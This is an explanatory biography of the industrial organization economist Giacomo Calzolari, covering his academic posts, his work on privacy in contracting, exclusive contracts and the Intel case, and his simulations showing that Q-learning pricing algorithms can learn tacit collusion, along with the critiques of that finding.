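# Giacomo Calzolari: career and research of an industrial organization economist

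## Who is Giacomo Calzolari, and what posts has he held?

Giacomo Calzolari (born 1969) is an Italian economist who studies how firms compete and the rules governments set for them. He is a professor at the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university in Florence, and has been one of its two provosts since March 2025. Outside economics, he is known mainly for one paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, published in the *American Economic Review* in October 2020 with Emilio Calvano, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. In their computer simulations, pricing programs that learned by trial and error ended up keeping prices high together without being programmed to do so. Calzolari's July 2024 *Curriculum Vitae* lists coverage of the paper in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and *Le Monde* and on US public radio. Much of that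 coverage dates from early 2019, when the paper was still a draft.

He was 51 when the journal published it, and he had already spent about twenty years on other subjects: contracts, the regulation of multinational firms, banking, and deals that bind customers to a dominant seller. Nearly all of that work is in industrial organization.

### The field, and what collusion means in it

Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, set prices and gain market power, meaning the ability to hold prices above the level that competition would allow. Typical questions are why flights cost more on a route with one airline than on a route with three, and whether a loyalty discount benefits customers or deprives a rival of them. Competition policy, which Americans call antitrust, consists of the laws and enforcement that stop firms from restricting competition. It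 draws on industrial organization because an authority that wants to forbid a contract has to explain how the contract hurts buyers, and the explanation usually comes from an economic model. Calzolari and Denicolò called for such an explanation in a 2016 column about the European case against the chip maker Intel, titled "Needed: A theory of harm for the Intel case".

His best-known work centres on collusion, which has a narrower meaning in economics than in ordinary speech. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each can post a high price or a low one. If both post the high price, each earns €100 a day. If only one posts the low price, it draws most of the drivers and earns €150, while the other earns €20. If both post the low price, each earns €60.

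For a single day, the low price is the better choice whatever the other station does, since €150 beats €100 and €60 beats €20. Both stations therefore post it and earn €60. That outcome is the competitive benchmark: the prices and profits that result when each firm does the best it can in a single round, given its rivals' prices. (Game theorists call it the one-shot Nash equilibrium.)

But the stations compete every day. Suppose each keeps its price high as long as the other does, and responds to a price cut by charging the low price from the next day on. A station that cuts its price earns an extra €50 that day, but only €60 instead of €100 each day after. By the third day it is €30 worse off than if it had left its price alone, so both stations keep their prices high. This is collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing price cuts.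 The threat of punishment is part of the definition, so two stations are not colluding in this sense if they charge high prices only because neither has noticed that it could gain by undercutting the other, even if drivers pay just as much.

If the two owners agree on the scheme over the phone, they have formed a cartel, which competition law forbids. But they may never speak. Each can watch the sign across the road, see that the other responds to price cuts with cuts, and leave the price where it is. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning collusion without any agreement or communication. Drivers pay the same as they would under a cartel, but there is no phone call for an investigator to find.

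### Training in Bologna and Toulouse

Calzolari earned his first degree, in economics, from the University of Bologna in 1994, with top honours. In 1998 he received a doctorate from Bologna and a master's-level diploma in advanced quantitative economics from the University of Toulouse. He held Bank of Italy scholarships in 1997 and 1998. He also earned a second doctorate at Toulouse under Jean-Charles Rochet, a theorist known for his work on banking. The CVs date the second doctorate to 2000, while *Giacomo Calzolari*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives 2001.

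Calzolari's Bologna doctorate appears in the 2024 CV and in the *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2021, but not in the *Formato europeo per il curriculum vitae*, a CV in Italian from January 2023. The short profiles on university websites mention only Toulouse.

His Toulouse thesis was titled "Essays of Information Economics". Information economics studies situations in which one party to a deal knows something the other does not. A regulator setting the price of electricity, for example, may not know what it costs the company to produce it, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate. Calzolari's unpublished papers from those years apply this reasoning to international firms. One from 1998 is about regulating a multinational enterprise, and another from 1999, written with Karim Diaw and Jérôme Pouyet, is about competition between regulators in different countries. In 2021 he still listed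 himself as an associate scholar of the Toulouse School of Economics, and in January 2022 he gave a memorial lecture there.

### Bologna, 2000 to 2018

He returned to work in Bologna, where the university gave him a research fellowship in 1999. He dates his employment there from 2000. He taught international trade to undergraduates until 2011. From 2003 he also taught industrial organization, a course he kept for fifteen years, along with a doctoral course on regulation and advanced industrial organization. Between 2001 and 2003 he taught Internet and Information Economics, long before he wrote anything on algorithms. He also helped write the 2012 Italian version of a standard textbook, *Industrial Organization* by Lynne Pepall, Daniel Richards and George Norman.

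Calzolari directed Bologna's PhD programme in economics from 2010 to 2013 and its international bachelor's programme in economics and finance from 2014 to 2017. From 2015 to 2017 he also oversaw research for the economics department, a post listed as "dean of research" in his 2024 CV and as *delegato alla ricerca*, or research delegate, in his Italian one. He was a visiting professor at Boston University in the academic year 2013–14 and had a shorter visiting post in Shanghai in November 2015.

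In these years he also helped build up the field in Italy. He coordinated a national research project on two-sided markets, funded by the Italian research ministry's 2007 round. In these markets, one business serves two groups that need each other, as a payment card serves shops and shoppers. In 2011 he founded a yearly conference on industrial organization, which he then helped run. Bologna shares the conference with Bocconi University in Milan and the Einaudi Institute for Economics and Finance in Rome.

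Calzolari still formally holds a post at the University of Bologna. In his 2024 CV he describes himself as on leave from its statistics department, and the university's *Giacomo Calzolari* page still lists him as a full professor. But according to the same page, he has moved to the EUI and is no longer active at Bologna, so a reference work that gives Bologna as his workplace is out of date.

### The European University Institute

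Calzolari joined the EUI in September 2018. The EUI, founded in 1972, takes no undergraduates and is legally an intergovernmental organisation rather than an Italian university. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Schioppa appointed new EUI Secretary General*, the six founding countries of the European Union created it, and its doctoral programmes cover economics, history, law, and political and social sciences. The first 70 researchers arrived in 1976, according to the programme for its fiftieth anniversary (EUI, 2026).

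From his first year at the Institute, Calzolari coordinated a research group on technology and society that spans its departments. His own research was turning towards algorithms, and having lawyers and political scientists as colleagues was presumably useful. Until 2022 he also coordinated a group on data-driven methods in the social sciences for CIVICA, an alliance of European universities. In 2021 he became one of the lead investigators on a €3.5 million CIVICA grant. He ran admissions to the doctoral programme from 2018 to 2021.

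Calzolari's senior posts at the EUI appear under different names online. He became dean of research in 2021, a title that Bruegel's profile still gives and the Italian CV translates as *prorettore alla ricerca*. In March 2025 the Institute created the office of provost and appointed two professors to it, Calzolari and the legal scholar Josephine van Zeben. His present title, according to the EUI's *Giacomo Calzolari* profile, is Provost for Research and External Relations. He oversees research strategy and the postdoctoral and fellowship programmes, and builds partnerships with other institutions, according to the EUI's *Provosts* page, which dates from March 2026. Van Zeben is responsible for education and the development of academic staff. Both support the president in running the academic side of the Institute, and both remain professors.

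### The Centre for Economic Policy Research

Almost every short biography of Calzolari also calls him a research fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) in London. He became an affiliate in 2007 and a fellow in 2014. *Centre for Economic Policy Research*, a description by EABCN, a network of researchers on the euro area's business cycle, dates the centre's founding to 1983 and describes its economists as affiliated with it but not on its payroll. According to CEPR, they stay at their own universities. The centre funds and coordinates research among them and brings the results to policymakers.

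The fellowship is a mark of standing among European economists, and it helps his papers reach officials quickly. CEPR takes no institutional positions on policy, so what he publishes through it reflects only his own and his co-authors' opinions.

### Journals

His most influential post outside the EUI is probably at the *International Journal of Industrial Organization*, where editors decide, with advice from referees, which papers to publish. He became an associate editor in 2011, co-editor in 2013 and chief editor in 2020. According to MaCCI, a competition research centre in Mannheim, the journal publishes both theoretical and empirical work and is the official journal of the European Association for Research in Industrial Economics. Calzolari has sat on that association's steering committee since 2016.

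Economists have also debated algorithmic collusion in the journal. Calzolari and his three co-authors published two of their follow-up papers there while he was chief editor. The first, from February 2021, is about algorithms that cannot observe their rivals' behaviour perfectly. The second, from June 2023, is about whether the collusion is "genuine or spurious", in the words of its title. The original experiment appeared in the *American Economic Review*, where he lists no editorial role.

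He has also co-edited *European Economy*, a journal on banks and their regulation, since 2015, and he co-edited *Labour*, a journal on the economics of work, from 2015 to 2020. In 2023 and 2024 he was editor in chief of a special issue of *Economic Policy* on artificial intelligence and the economy.

### Advice to authorities

Calzolari's most important advisory appointment is his seat on the Economic Advisory Group on Competition Policy, which he has held since 2017. The group advises the European Commission's competition department, which investigates cartels and reviews mergers for the whole EU. According to Bayes Business School's *Dr Giacinta Cestone appointed to prestigious European advisory group*, the Commission's chief competition economist proposes the members, the commissioner nominates them, and their task is to improve the economic reasoning behind the department's policy. DICE,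 an institute for competition economics in Düsseldorf, puts the membership at 15 in *Joel Stiebale joined the Economic Advisory Group on Competition Policy*. The list that Bayes Business School published included Calzolari and two of his co-authors, Denicolò and Cestone.

His work for national authorities is harder to assess because his list of it mixes advisory roles with talks. The EUI says he has advised several of them, and in his 2024 CV Calzolari lists himself as an adviser to the Belgian Competition Authority in 2024. For Italy's authority, he lists serving on a selection board in 2023 and advising that same year on how recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers, affect competition. The list also includes a 2020 item on loyalty discounts for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which was a seminar according to his 2021 CV. The 2022 entry for South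 Africa's competition authority appears elsewhere in the 2024 CV as an invited talk.

In January 2021, Calzolari appeared as an expert before the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence. At the committee's request, he also wrote *Artificial Intelligence market and capital flows*, a study of AI in finance with recommendations for regulation. The year before, he and his regular co-authors on banking, Giorgio Barba Navaretti and Alberto Pozzolo, had written a report for the Parliament on what supervisors should learn from the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard.

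Many economists in this field also work for companies, often as experts in cases that authorities bring. Calzolari's CVs list no such work, though a CV doesn't have to disclose every interest. The closest entries are talks and workshops at Italian banks, including one at Intesa Sanpaolo's artificial intelligence laboratory in October 2020.

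## What did he study before he turned to AI?

Like his Toulouse thesis, much of Calzolari's early work is about deals in which one side has private information. A seller, for example, rarely knows how much a buyer is willing to pay. Airlines handle this by offering a cheap ticket with restrictions and an expensive flexible one, and letting travellers choose. But business travellers can buy the cheap ticket too, so the airline has to price the flexible one low enough that they don't. The amount they save as a result is called an information rent, and a good deal of contract theory is about how sellers try to reduce it.

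### Why a seller might keep a buyer's secrets

Calzolari wrote most of his contract theory with Alessandro Pavan of Northwestern University. Calzolari and Pavan (2004) showed that a seller often earns more by keeping private what it learns about a buyer, even if the next seller to deal with that buyer would pay for the information. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the paper, *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, in 2006.

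An invented example shows why. An airline flies 100 people to a city with one hotel. Seventy are business travellers who would pay €200 for a room, and thirty are tourists who would pay €120. The hotel cannot tell them apart, so it charges €200 and takes in €14,000, since filling every room at €120 would bring only €12,000. The airline knows from its ticket sales which passengers are tourists. If it gives the hotel a list of 65 names, with all the tourists and half the business travellers, the hotel earns more from the people on the list by charging them €120.

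A business traveller who buys the flexible fare has an even chance of saving €80 on the room, which is worth €40 on average, while anyone who books as a tourist is certain to be on the list and saves the full €80. To keep business travellers from booking as tourists, the airline has to cut the flexible fare by €40, which costs it €2,800. The hotel gains only €800 from the list, so the airline loses even if the hotel hands over all of that gain.

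Calzolari and Pavan proved that full privacy is the first seller's best policy under three conditions. The first seller must have no stake in what the second one sells. Buyers who value one product more must also value the other more. And the first purchase must not change what the second is worth to either side. If any of these conditions fails, the first seller should sometimes disclose, even for free. An airline that earns a commission on hotel bookings may want the hotel to cut its price. A software company may want its customers to get a discount on a program that runs on its system.

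Buyers can gain from disclosure too. In the commission case, if the second seller would otherwise have charged a high price, disclosure benefits the buyer and the first seller without hurting the second. These results all assume that sellers keep their privacy promises and that buyers believe them, which is a strong assumption for online shops.

Calzolari had worked on this problem since his Toulouse years. EconPapers' bibliographic listing, *Details about Giacomo Calzolari*, includes a 2000 conference paper on how information passes between parties who contract with the same person.

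### Regulators and supervisors in different countries

Calzolari published on the regulation of multinational firms in 2001 and 2004. A power company that operates in two countries, for example, has two regulators, each concerned mainly with its own country. What the company tells one regulator about its costs may reach the other. He later wrote with Carlo Scarpa about regulating a "national champion" that also does business abroad.

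He began writing about multinational banks with Gyöngyi Lóránth in 2001. In November 2014, the European Central Bank took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks. His paper *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (2019), written with Jean-Edouard Colliard, deals with this change.

When a bank operates in two countries, its national supervisors have a coordination problem. Each can inspect the part of the bank in its own country, and a closer inspection may reveal trouble early enough to reduce the public cost of a failure. But each has little reason to consider losses in the other country. A supranational supervisor considers losses in both countries, which lowers the public cost of a failure as long as the bank itself stays the same.

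The bank, however, can reorganise. It can operate abroad through a subsidiary, which is a separate company, or a branch, which is legally part of the parent. The choice affects who bears the losses and therefore how much a supervisor gains by inspecting. To reduce inspection, the bank may turn a subsidiary into a branch, or the reverse, when the new supervisor takes over. Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth identified cases in which this response leaves the public worse off than under national supervision. Their result is a warning about how to design the reform and doesn't imply that supervision should stay national.

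Calzolari's first prize for a research paper also came from work on governments and trade. With Giovanni Immordino, he wrote "Hormone Beefs, Chlorinated Chickens and International Trade", about foods that one country considers safe and another refuses to import. The *European Economic Review* published it in 2005. According to his CV, the paper won the European Economic Association's Young Economist Award in 2000, so the prize presumably went to an early version. The two also published an article in Italian in 2001 on genetically modified organisms and scientific uncertainty.

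### Exclusive contracts

Calzolari worked with Vincenzo Denicolò on exclusive contracts, under which a buyer agrees not to buy from the seller's rivals. Competition authorities worry about these contracts when the seller is dominant. In the 1970s, Chicago school scholars, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that a buyer would want something in return for giving up its alternatives, and so would have no reason to sign a contract that made it worse off. An equally efficient rival could also respond with its own exclusive offer. Any theory of how exclusive contracts cause harm still has to answer this objection.

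Most later answers assumed that someone was absent when the parties signed, such as a competitor that had not yet entered the market. In many cases, though, the competitor has been selling for years. Calzolari and Denicolò built a theory for those cases based on private information.

If sellers knew exactly what each buyer would pay, exclusivity would be pointless in their setting. A seller would try to maximize the buyer's gain and then charge for it, and a buyer who likes variety gains most by buying from both firms. When demand is hidden, buyers with high demand keep an information rent. The seller can shrink this rent by making the contract meant for low-demand buyers less attractive to high-demand ones. Without exclusivity, it does this by selling low-demand buyers less of its own product. An exclusive contract lets it take away the rival's product instead, so much of the loss falls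 on the rival.

They worked this out in two papers in the *American Economic Review*. The first began as a discussion paper, Calzolari and Denicolò (2009), in *Competition with exclusive contracts and market-share discounts*, and appeared in the journal in 2013. The second is Calzolari and Denicolò (2015), in *Exclusive contracts and market dominance*. For their explicit solutions, both use a buyer whose benefit from buying quantities q_A and q_B of two products is

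u = θ(q_A + q_B) − ½(1 − γ)(q_A² + q_B²) − γ q_A q_B.

Only the buyer knows θ, the strength of its demand, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The parameter γ measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated goods to ½ for perfect substitutes. A buyer who takes q from each firm instead of 2q from one gains (1 − 2γ)q², which is the value of variety. The papers differ mainly in their sellers.

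| | 2013 paper | 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Two identical firms with different products | A dominant firm with lower costs or a better product, facing one rival or many small ones |
| Contracts | Quantity-based prices, exclusive contracts and market-share discounts | Quantity-based prices and exclusive contracts |
| Who signs exclusive contracts | Nobody, although both firms offer them | Some buyers with lower demand |
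| Effect of exclusive contracts on buyers | Lower prices | Harm if the advantage is large, benefit if it is small |

### A worked illustration

The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than either model. A bakery wants up to two sacks of flour a week. One sack is worth €55 to it, two sacks from the same mill are worth €90, and one sack from each of two mills is worth €100, because different flours suit different breads. A mill has to charge the same price for every sack unless it offers an exclusive contract. This restriction stands in for hidden demand because both keep the mills from capturing everything the bakery gains.

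In the first case, the two mills are equal, each with costs of €30 a sack. Without exclusive contracts, each sells the bakery one sack for €45, the value that a second flour adds to the first. Each mill earns €15, and the bakery gains €10. Neither mill wants to undercut the other, because to win the whole order it would have to charge less than €35 a sack, and would then earn less than €10 in total.

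If exclusive contracts are allowed, one mill can offer the bakery two sacks for €79 on condition that it buys nothing from the other. The bakery would gain €11 instead of €10, and the mill would earn €19 instead of €15. The other mill responds with a lower offer, and the bidding continues until the price reaches cost, €60 for two sacks, which would leave the bakery with €30. The bakery still likes variety, so it buys one sack from each mill, but it will no longer pay more than €35 for either. The price has fallen by €10 although nobody has signed an exclusive contract. Each mill now earns €5 instead of €15, so both would be better off if the law banned exclusive offers.

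In the next case, one mill has a large advantage because its costs are €10 a sack, while the other flour comes from small mills that sell at their cost of €40. Without exclusive contracts, the large mill does best by selling both sacks at €30 each. If it charged more, the bakery would buy its second sack from a small mill. The bakery gains €30.

Suppose the large mill then sells only to customers who buy nothing elsewhere. It can raise its price to €35, the price it would charge if the small mills did not exist. The bakery's gain falls to €20. If the bakery refuses, its best option is to buy one sack from the small mills at €40, for a gain of €15. So it signs, and the large mill doesn't have to compensate it.

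### Why the size of the advantage matters

In both cases, an exclusive offer makes firms compete for the whole order instead of for one more sack. Between equal firms this competition is fierce, because the differences between their products no longer protect them. A dominant firm benefits, because a buyer who refuses its offer also loses the gain on all the units it wanted from that firm anyway.

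This also answers the Chicago question. Calzolari and Denicolò explained in a 2013 draft of *Exclusive contracts and market dominance* that buyers sign because the contract is the best one on offer. They would be better off if exclusive contracts were banned, but the prices they would pay under a ban are no longer available.

In the full model, a dominant firm with a large advantage imposes exclusivity only on buyers with lower demand. Buyers with high demand still purchase both products, in the same quantities as under a ban, but pay the dominant firm an extra fixed fee. Rivals lose sales but stay in the market. An authority that relied on this theory would therefore not have to prove that the contracts drove anyone out of business or lasted a long time.

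It would have to show that the advantage was large. In slides for a December 2014 conference, Calzolari and Denicolò (2014) suggested inferring this from market shares. That is practical, but it is somewhat circular because exclusive contracts raise the dominant firm's share in their theory.

The 2013 paper also covers market-share discounts, which a buyer gets for making a given share of its purchases from one seller. Between equal firms, these discounts have the opposite effect to exclusive contracts, even though they look like a milder form of them. Each firm can use them to put a kind of tax on the other's sales, which raises prices. In the 2009 draft, Calzolari and Denicolò called the combined effect of allowing both kinds of contract ambiguous. In the published abstract, they state simply that market-share discounts raise prices and harm buyers. The best policy in the draft's model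 is to allow exclusive contracts and ban market-share discounts, a combination they noted was rare in practice.

The Association of Competition Economics gave the 2013 paper its best paper award in 2014. Calzolari later served on the association's steering committee.

### The Intel case

In January 2016, two months after the second paper appeared, Calzolari and Denicolò published their column about Intel on the policy site VoxEU. In 2009 the European Commission had fined the company more than €1 billion for giving computer makers rebates if they bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. Intel's main rival, AMD, was already in the market and stayed there, so theories about keeping out new entrants did not fit the case well. In the column, Calzolari and Denicolò called for a theory of harm, and the 2015 paper had supplied a candidate.

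The case came to depend on the "as-efficient competitor" test, which the two economists distrusted. The test is whether a rival with the same costs as the dominant firm could have matched that firm's offers without making a loss. In their theory, exclusive contracts do the most damage when the rival is less efficient, so a test that assumes an equally efficient rival can clear harmful contracts. In their 2014 slides, they describe the approach as possibly "fundamentally flawed".

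The courts eventually ruled against the Commission. According to the European University Institute's *The Intel Saga* (2022), the transcript of a round table in Florence, the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back because the lower court had not reviewed the Commission's use of the test. In January 2022 the General Court found mistakes in how the Commission had applied the test and ruled for Intel. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in October 2024.

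In *Incapacitating the Competition*, Grigolon and Sovinsky (2026) consider the theory consistent with Intel's ability to hold its share of about 80% while AMD's technology improved. But the harm they measured, using evidence from the litigation and personal computer sales data for 2002 to 2009, spread through a different mechanism. When Intel restricted one computer maker, other makers also bought less from AMD, apparently because lost sales made AMD a less dependable supplier. Each additional severe restriction on one firm cut AMD's share at the others by 0.3 percentage points in the short run and by 2.6 points in the long run, about a quarter of its average share.

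The 2015 theory leaves this channel out because it covers a single period, so a rival's sales today can't affect what it can supply later. Both kinds of harm can occur together, so Grigolon and Sovinsky don't refute the theory, but an authority that looked only at the buyers under contract would miss part of the harm.

Two other features of the model fit the case poorly. It predicts that the buyers with the highest demand will purchase from both firms, yet Dell, one of Intel's main customers, bought only from Intel until 2006. This is only a warning sign, because demand in the model is not quite the same as size. The model also gives buyers no bargaining power. At the Florence round table, the lawyer Jean-François Bellis recounted how Hewlett-Packard had threatened to move more of its business to AMD unless Intel offered better prices. Bellis represented an industry association that supported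 Intel, but if his account is right, at least one buyer was bargaining hard.

Calzolari and Denicolò have since shifted their main focus away from exclusion. In *Exploiting rivals' strengths* (2021), they found that a dominant firm may earn more by keeping its rivals in the market in a marginal role and profiting from their technology.

### When the collaborations began

Calzolari was working with Denicolò by December 2009, the date of their discussion paper. The earliest paper with Emilio Calvano and Sergio Pastorello that EconPapers lists is from 2018 and is about pricing algorithms, which helps to date his turn to that subject.

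Denicolò may have joined that project late. Calzolari's old Bologna page, whose newest entries date from around January 2018, lists "Algorithmic pricing and collusion" as work in progress with only Calvano and Pastorello. Calzolari had already studied collusion by then. The same page includes his 2017 paper with Giancarlo Spagnolo on collusion among suppliers, a revision of work he first circulated in 2009.

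## How did he come to pricing algorithms, and what did the experiments show?

In 2016 Calzolari and Emilio Calvano, then colleagues in Bologna, rode across the city by scooter to the university's computer science department. They talked to artificial intelligence specialists and left with a stack of material to study. The story comes from *When Computers Collude* (2019), a piece in Planet Money's US public radio newsletter that quotes Calvano but not Calzolari.

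They wanted to know whether pricing software could learn to collude on its own. Airlines had used such software for decades, but programmers decided its strategy. Newer programs learned by experimenting, and legal scholars and officials worried that they might arrive at tacit collusion. Evidence was scarce because firms rarely disclose how their software works, and the mathematics of several programs learning at once was too hard to solve. The economists therefore simulated a market on a computer.

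CEPR released the first results on 20 December 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018). That draft suggested that algorithms may be better than people at colluding tacitly. The *American Economic Review* published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in October 2020. The final version was more cautious and acknowledged that it had no direct comparison with people.

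### Two sellers and fifteen prices

The basic market has two sellers with similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1 to make. In every round both sellers set a price at the same moment. The first seller's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1], with μ = 0.25.

A seller sells more when its own price is lower or its rival's is higher. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy neither product.

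At the competitive benchmark, each seller charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 a round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.3375 on each. These figures come from *Artificial Collusion* (2022), in which den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, researchers in the Netherlands, critique the experiment in detail.

Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. The algorithm can choose among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and its record of past prices covers only the previous round. With two sellers, that gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. A table of 3,375 cells holds the algorithm's estimate of the total profit that will follow from each price in each situation. In these estimates, profit counts for 95% as much with each round of delay (a discount factor of δ = 0.95).

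After each round, the algorithm updates a single cell, the one for the situation s it was in and the price p it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in s′].

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, s′ is the situation it is in now, and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.15, the cell holds 5.60, the algorithm earns 0.32, and the best cell for the new situation holds 5.80. The bracket comes to 0.32 + 0.95 × 5.80 = 5.83, so the cell rises to 5.63. The rule doesn't describe demand, costs or how a rival might react.

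The algorithm can learn what a price earns only by trying it, so in round t it has probability e^(−βt) of picking a price at random instead of the one that looks best. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 0.000004, so about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million.

A run ended when neither algorithm's estimate of the best price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. The economists did 1,000 runs for each setting and tried 10,000 combinations of α and β.

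### What the algorithms earned

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is now the average profit per seller once the algorithms have settled, πN is the competitive profit and πM the monopoly profit. A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means that the sellers do as well as a monopolist. In the main setting the average was 0.85. Each seller therefore earned about 0.223 + 0.85 × (0.3375 − 0.223) = 0.320 a round, some 44% more than under competition. Across all the combinations of α and β, the average gain lay between 70% and 90%.

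The economists then changed the market in various ways.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Random swings in demand, small or larger | 80% or 70% |
| A second or third seller that comes and goes at random | Under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

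The gain falls with more sellers partly because the algorithms learn less well. With three sellers the table grows to about 50,000 cells, so the same amount of experimenting tries each cell less often. When the economists allowed more experimenting, the gain rose to about 75%.

The scale also somewhat overstates what the algorithms achieve. Most of the 15 prices lie above the competitive one, so two sellers that choose prices at random earn about 0.280 each, according to den Boer and colleagues, which is already a gain of about 0.50 on the scale.

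The gain fell sharply when collusion could not work, which is a better sign that the algorithms had learned something. When Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory, so that they could not punish a price cut, the gain nearly vanished. When they lowered δ, the weight on future profits, to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered less, the gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 points of that could come from rounding, because the exact competitive price is not among the 15 prices the algorithms could choose.

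### The forced price cut

The economists tested whether anything deterred the algorithms from undercutting each other. Once the algorithms had settled on their strategies, the economists forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both return to the strategies they had learned.

In many runs both sellers had settled at a price of 1.78. The most profitable cut for one seller is then to about 1.62, which by the demand formula raises its profit that round from 0.32 to 0.35. In the next round the rival drops to about 1.54 and the seller that cut first drops to just above that, so both earn only about 0.25. Prices then climb back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. Overall, the seller that cut first loses 3–4% of its discounted profit. Across the 1,000 runs, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

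Even if the forced cut takes the price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both algorithms fall to around 1.55 in the next round. This suggests punishment, because prices that were merely drifting back to their resting point would not be expected to move further away first. In the 2018 draft, the economists described the punishments as proportional to the cut, but in the published version they reported only a slight and irregular relation.

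The algorithms never learned to use a permanent price war, the harshest punishment in the textbooks. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' random experiments, because sooner or later one of them tries a low price by chance, and both would then be stuck in a price war forever.

### Slow learning and new partners

The algorithms learned slowly. At the midpoint of the ranges for α and β, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years if they set a new price every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before then, but Calvano and colleagues still called the time scale an open issue and described their work as a proof of concept.

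A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation before using it. To see how much of the training would carry over, the economists paired each trained algorithm with a partner from a different run. The average gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore shortens the process considerably, but it doesn't let algorithms that trained separately collude from the first day.

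### Genuine or spurious collusion?

High prices can also come from bad learning, if an algorithm never learns that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues had explained in 2018 that the distinction between such mistakes and real collusion matters for policy, because better software should make the mistakes rarer but might make the collusion worse.

In 2021 the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed how easily such mistakes occur. They had two algorithms sell the same product, which cost each of them 2, to customers willing to pay up to 10. The algorithms had no memory and so could not collude, yet prices settled far above cost. These algorithms, like those in the 2020 paper, updated one cell at a time, which raised the suspicion that the earlier result was the same kind of mistake.

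In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the cause was the way the algorithms experimented. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had set the initial values in the table far too high. Each price an algorithm tried then earned less than the value in its cell, so the algorithm lowered that value and moved on to another price. Once the values had fallen to realistic levels, this experimenting stopped. The method is common in computer science, but it can mislead an algorithm whose rival is changing its prices at the same time.

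Calvano and colleagues reran the test both ways, with a cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. With the inflated starting values, algorithms without memory again settled on prices well above cost. With random experimenting, they almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Given a one-round memory, the randomly experimenting algorithms charged high prices only if they also gave enough weight to future profit.

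Two years later, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published a longer version, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), which added the forced price cut. Algorithms that had experimented at random punished the cut. Those with inflated starting values did not punish it when they lacked memory or gave future profit almost no weight.

The reply is convincing about the 2020 experiment, which used random experimentation and included the tests without memory or patience. But it also means that the result depends on a choice the programmer makes. The economists also left open why their algorithms learned to punish price increases as well as cuts, which they called puzzling. Xavier Lambin of ESSEC Business School, who had pointed this out with a co-author, regards the apparent punishments as spurious and attributes the high prices to both algorithms learning at once.

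### Does the punishment test hold up?

The 2021 reply does not address a later critique by den Boer and colleagues, who challenged the forced price cut itself. They simplified the market to two prices, high and low, to list every possible strategy. In about 57% of their runs, the algorithms did not reach a collusive equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that punish undercutting and that neither seller could improve on. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so some of those high prices must have had another cause.

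They also constructed two strategies, for sellers A and B, that pass the test without being an equilibrium. If A is forced to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, and A loses money. But if B cuts its price, A doesn't respond. B could therefore undercut A forever, and fails to do so only because its own strategy is poor.

This is a good argument against relying on the price pattern alone, but Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible response to each algorithm's rival and compared it with what the algorithm did. In the main setting, the algorithms gave up 0.2% of their potential profit on average, and about half the runs were exact equilibria. B gives up about 8%, so pairs like A and B can't have been common. A single price cut raises profit if the rival doesn't respond, so an algorithm that charges a high price and has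 almost nothing to gain by changing its strategy must be facing some kind of punishment.

The objection about time is harder to answer. With a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1% of what the algorithm is supposed to maximize, and until then it chooses nearly every price at random. The profit from collusion therefore comes so late that it adds almost nothing to the total. Giving the future more weight does not solve the problem, because in the two-price market the collusive equilibria disappeared as the discount factor approached 1.

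*Management Science* published the critique online in June 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). In the abstract of the published paper, *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel add that both sellers must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. They argue that this much synchronization suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement first. They also report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning. This is a strong case that Q-learning is not a practical danger, though it leaves open what faster or more capable software might do.

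### Later experiments

In the 2020 experiment, each algorithm saw its rival's price exactly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) then tested a setting in which a low market price could mean either that a rival had cheated or that demand was weak, in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*. The algorithms still learned to collude. Low prices set off price wars that were harsh at first and then faded, and this sometimes happened because demand was weak, when nobody had cheated. The published abstract includes the condition that the algorithms get enough time to finish learning, which was missing from the abstract of the November 2020 draft.

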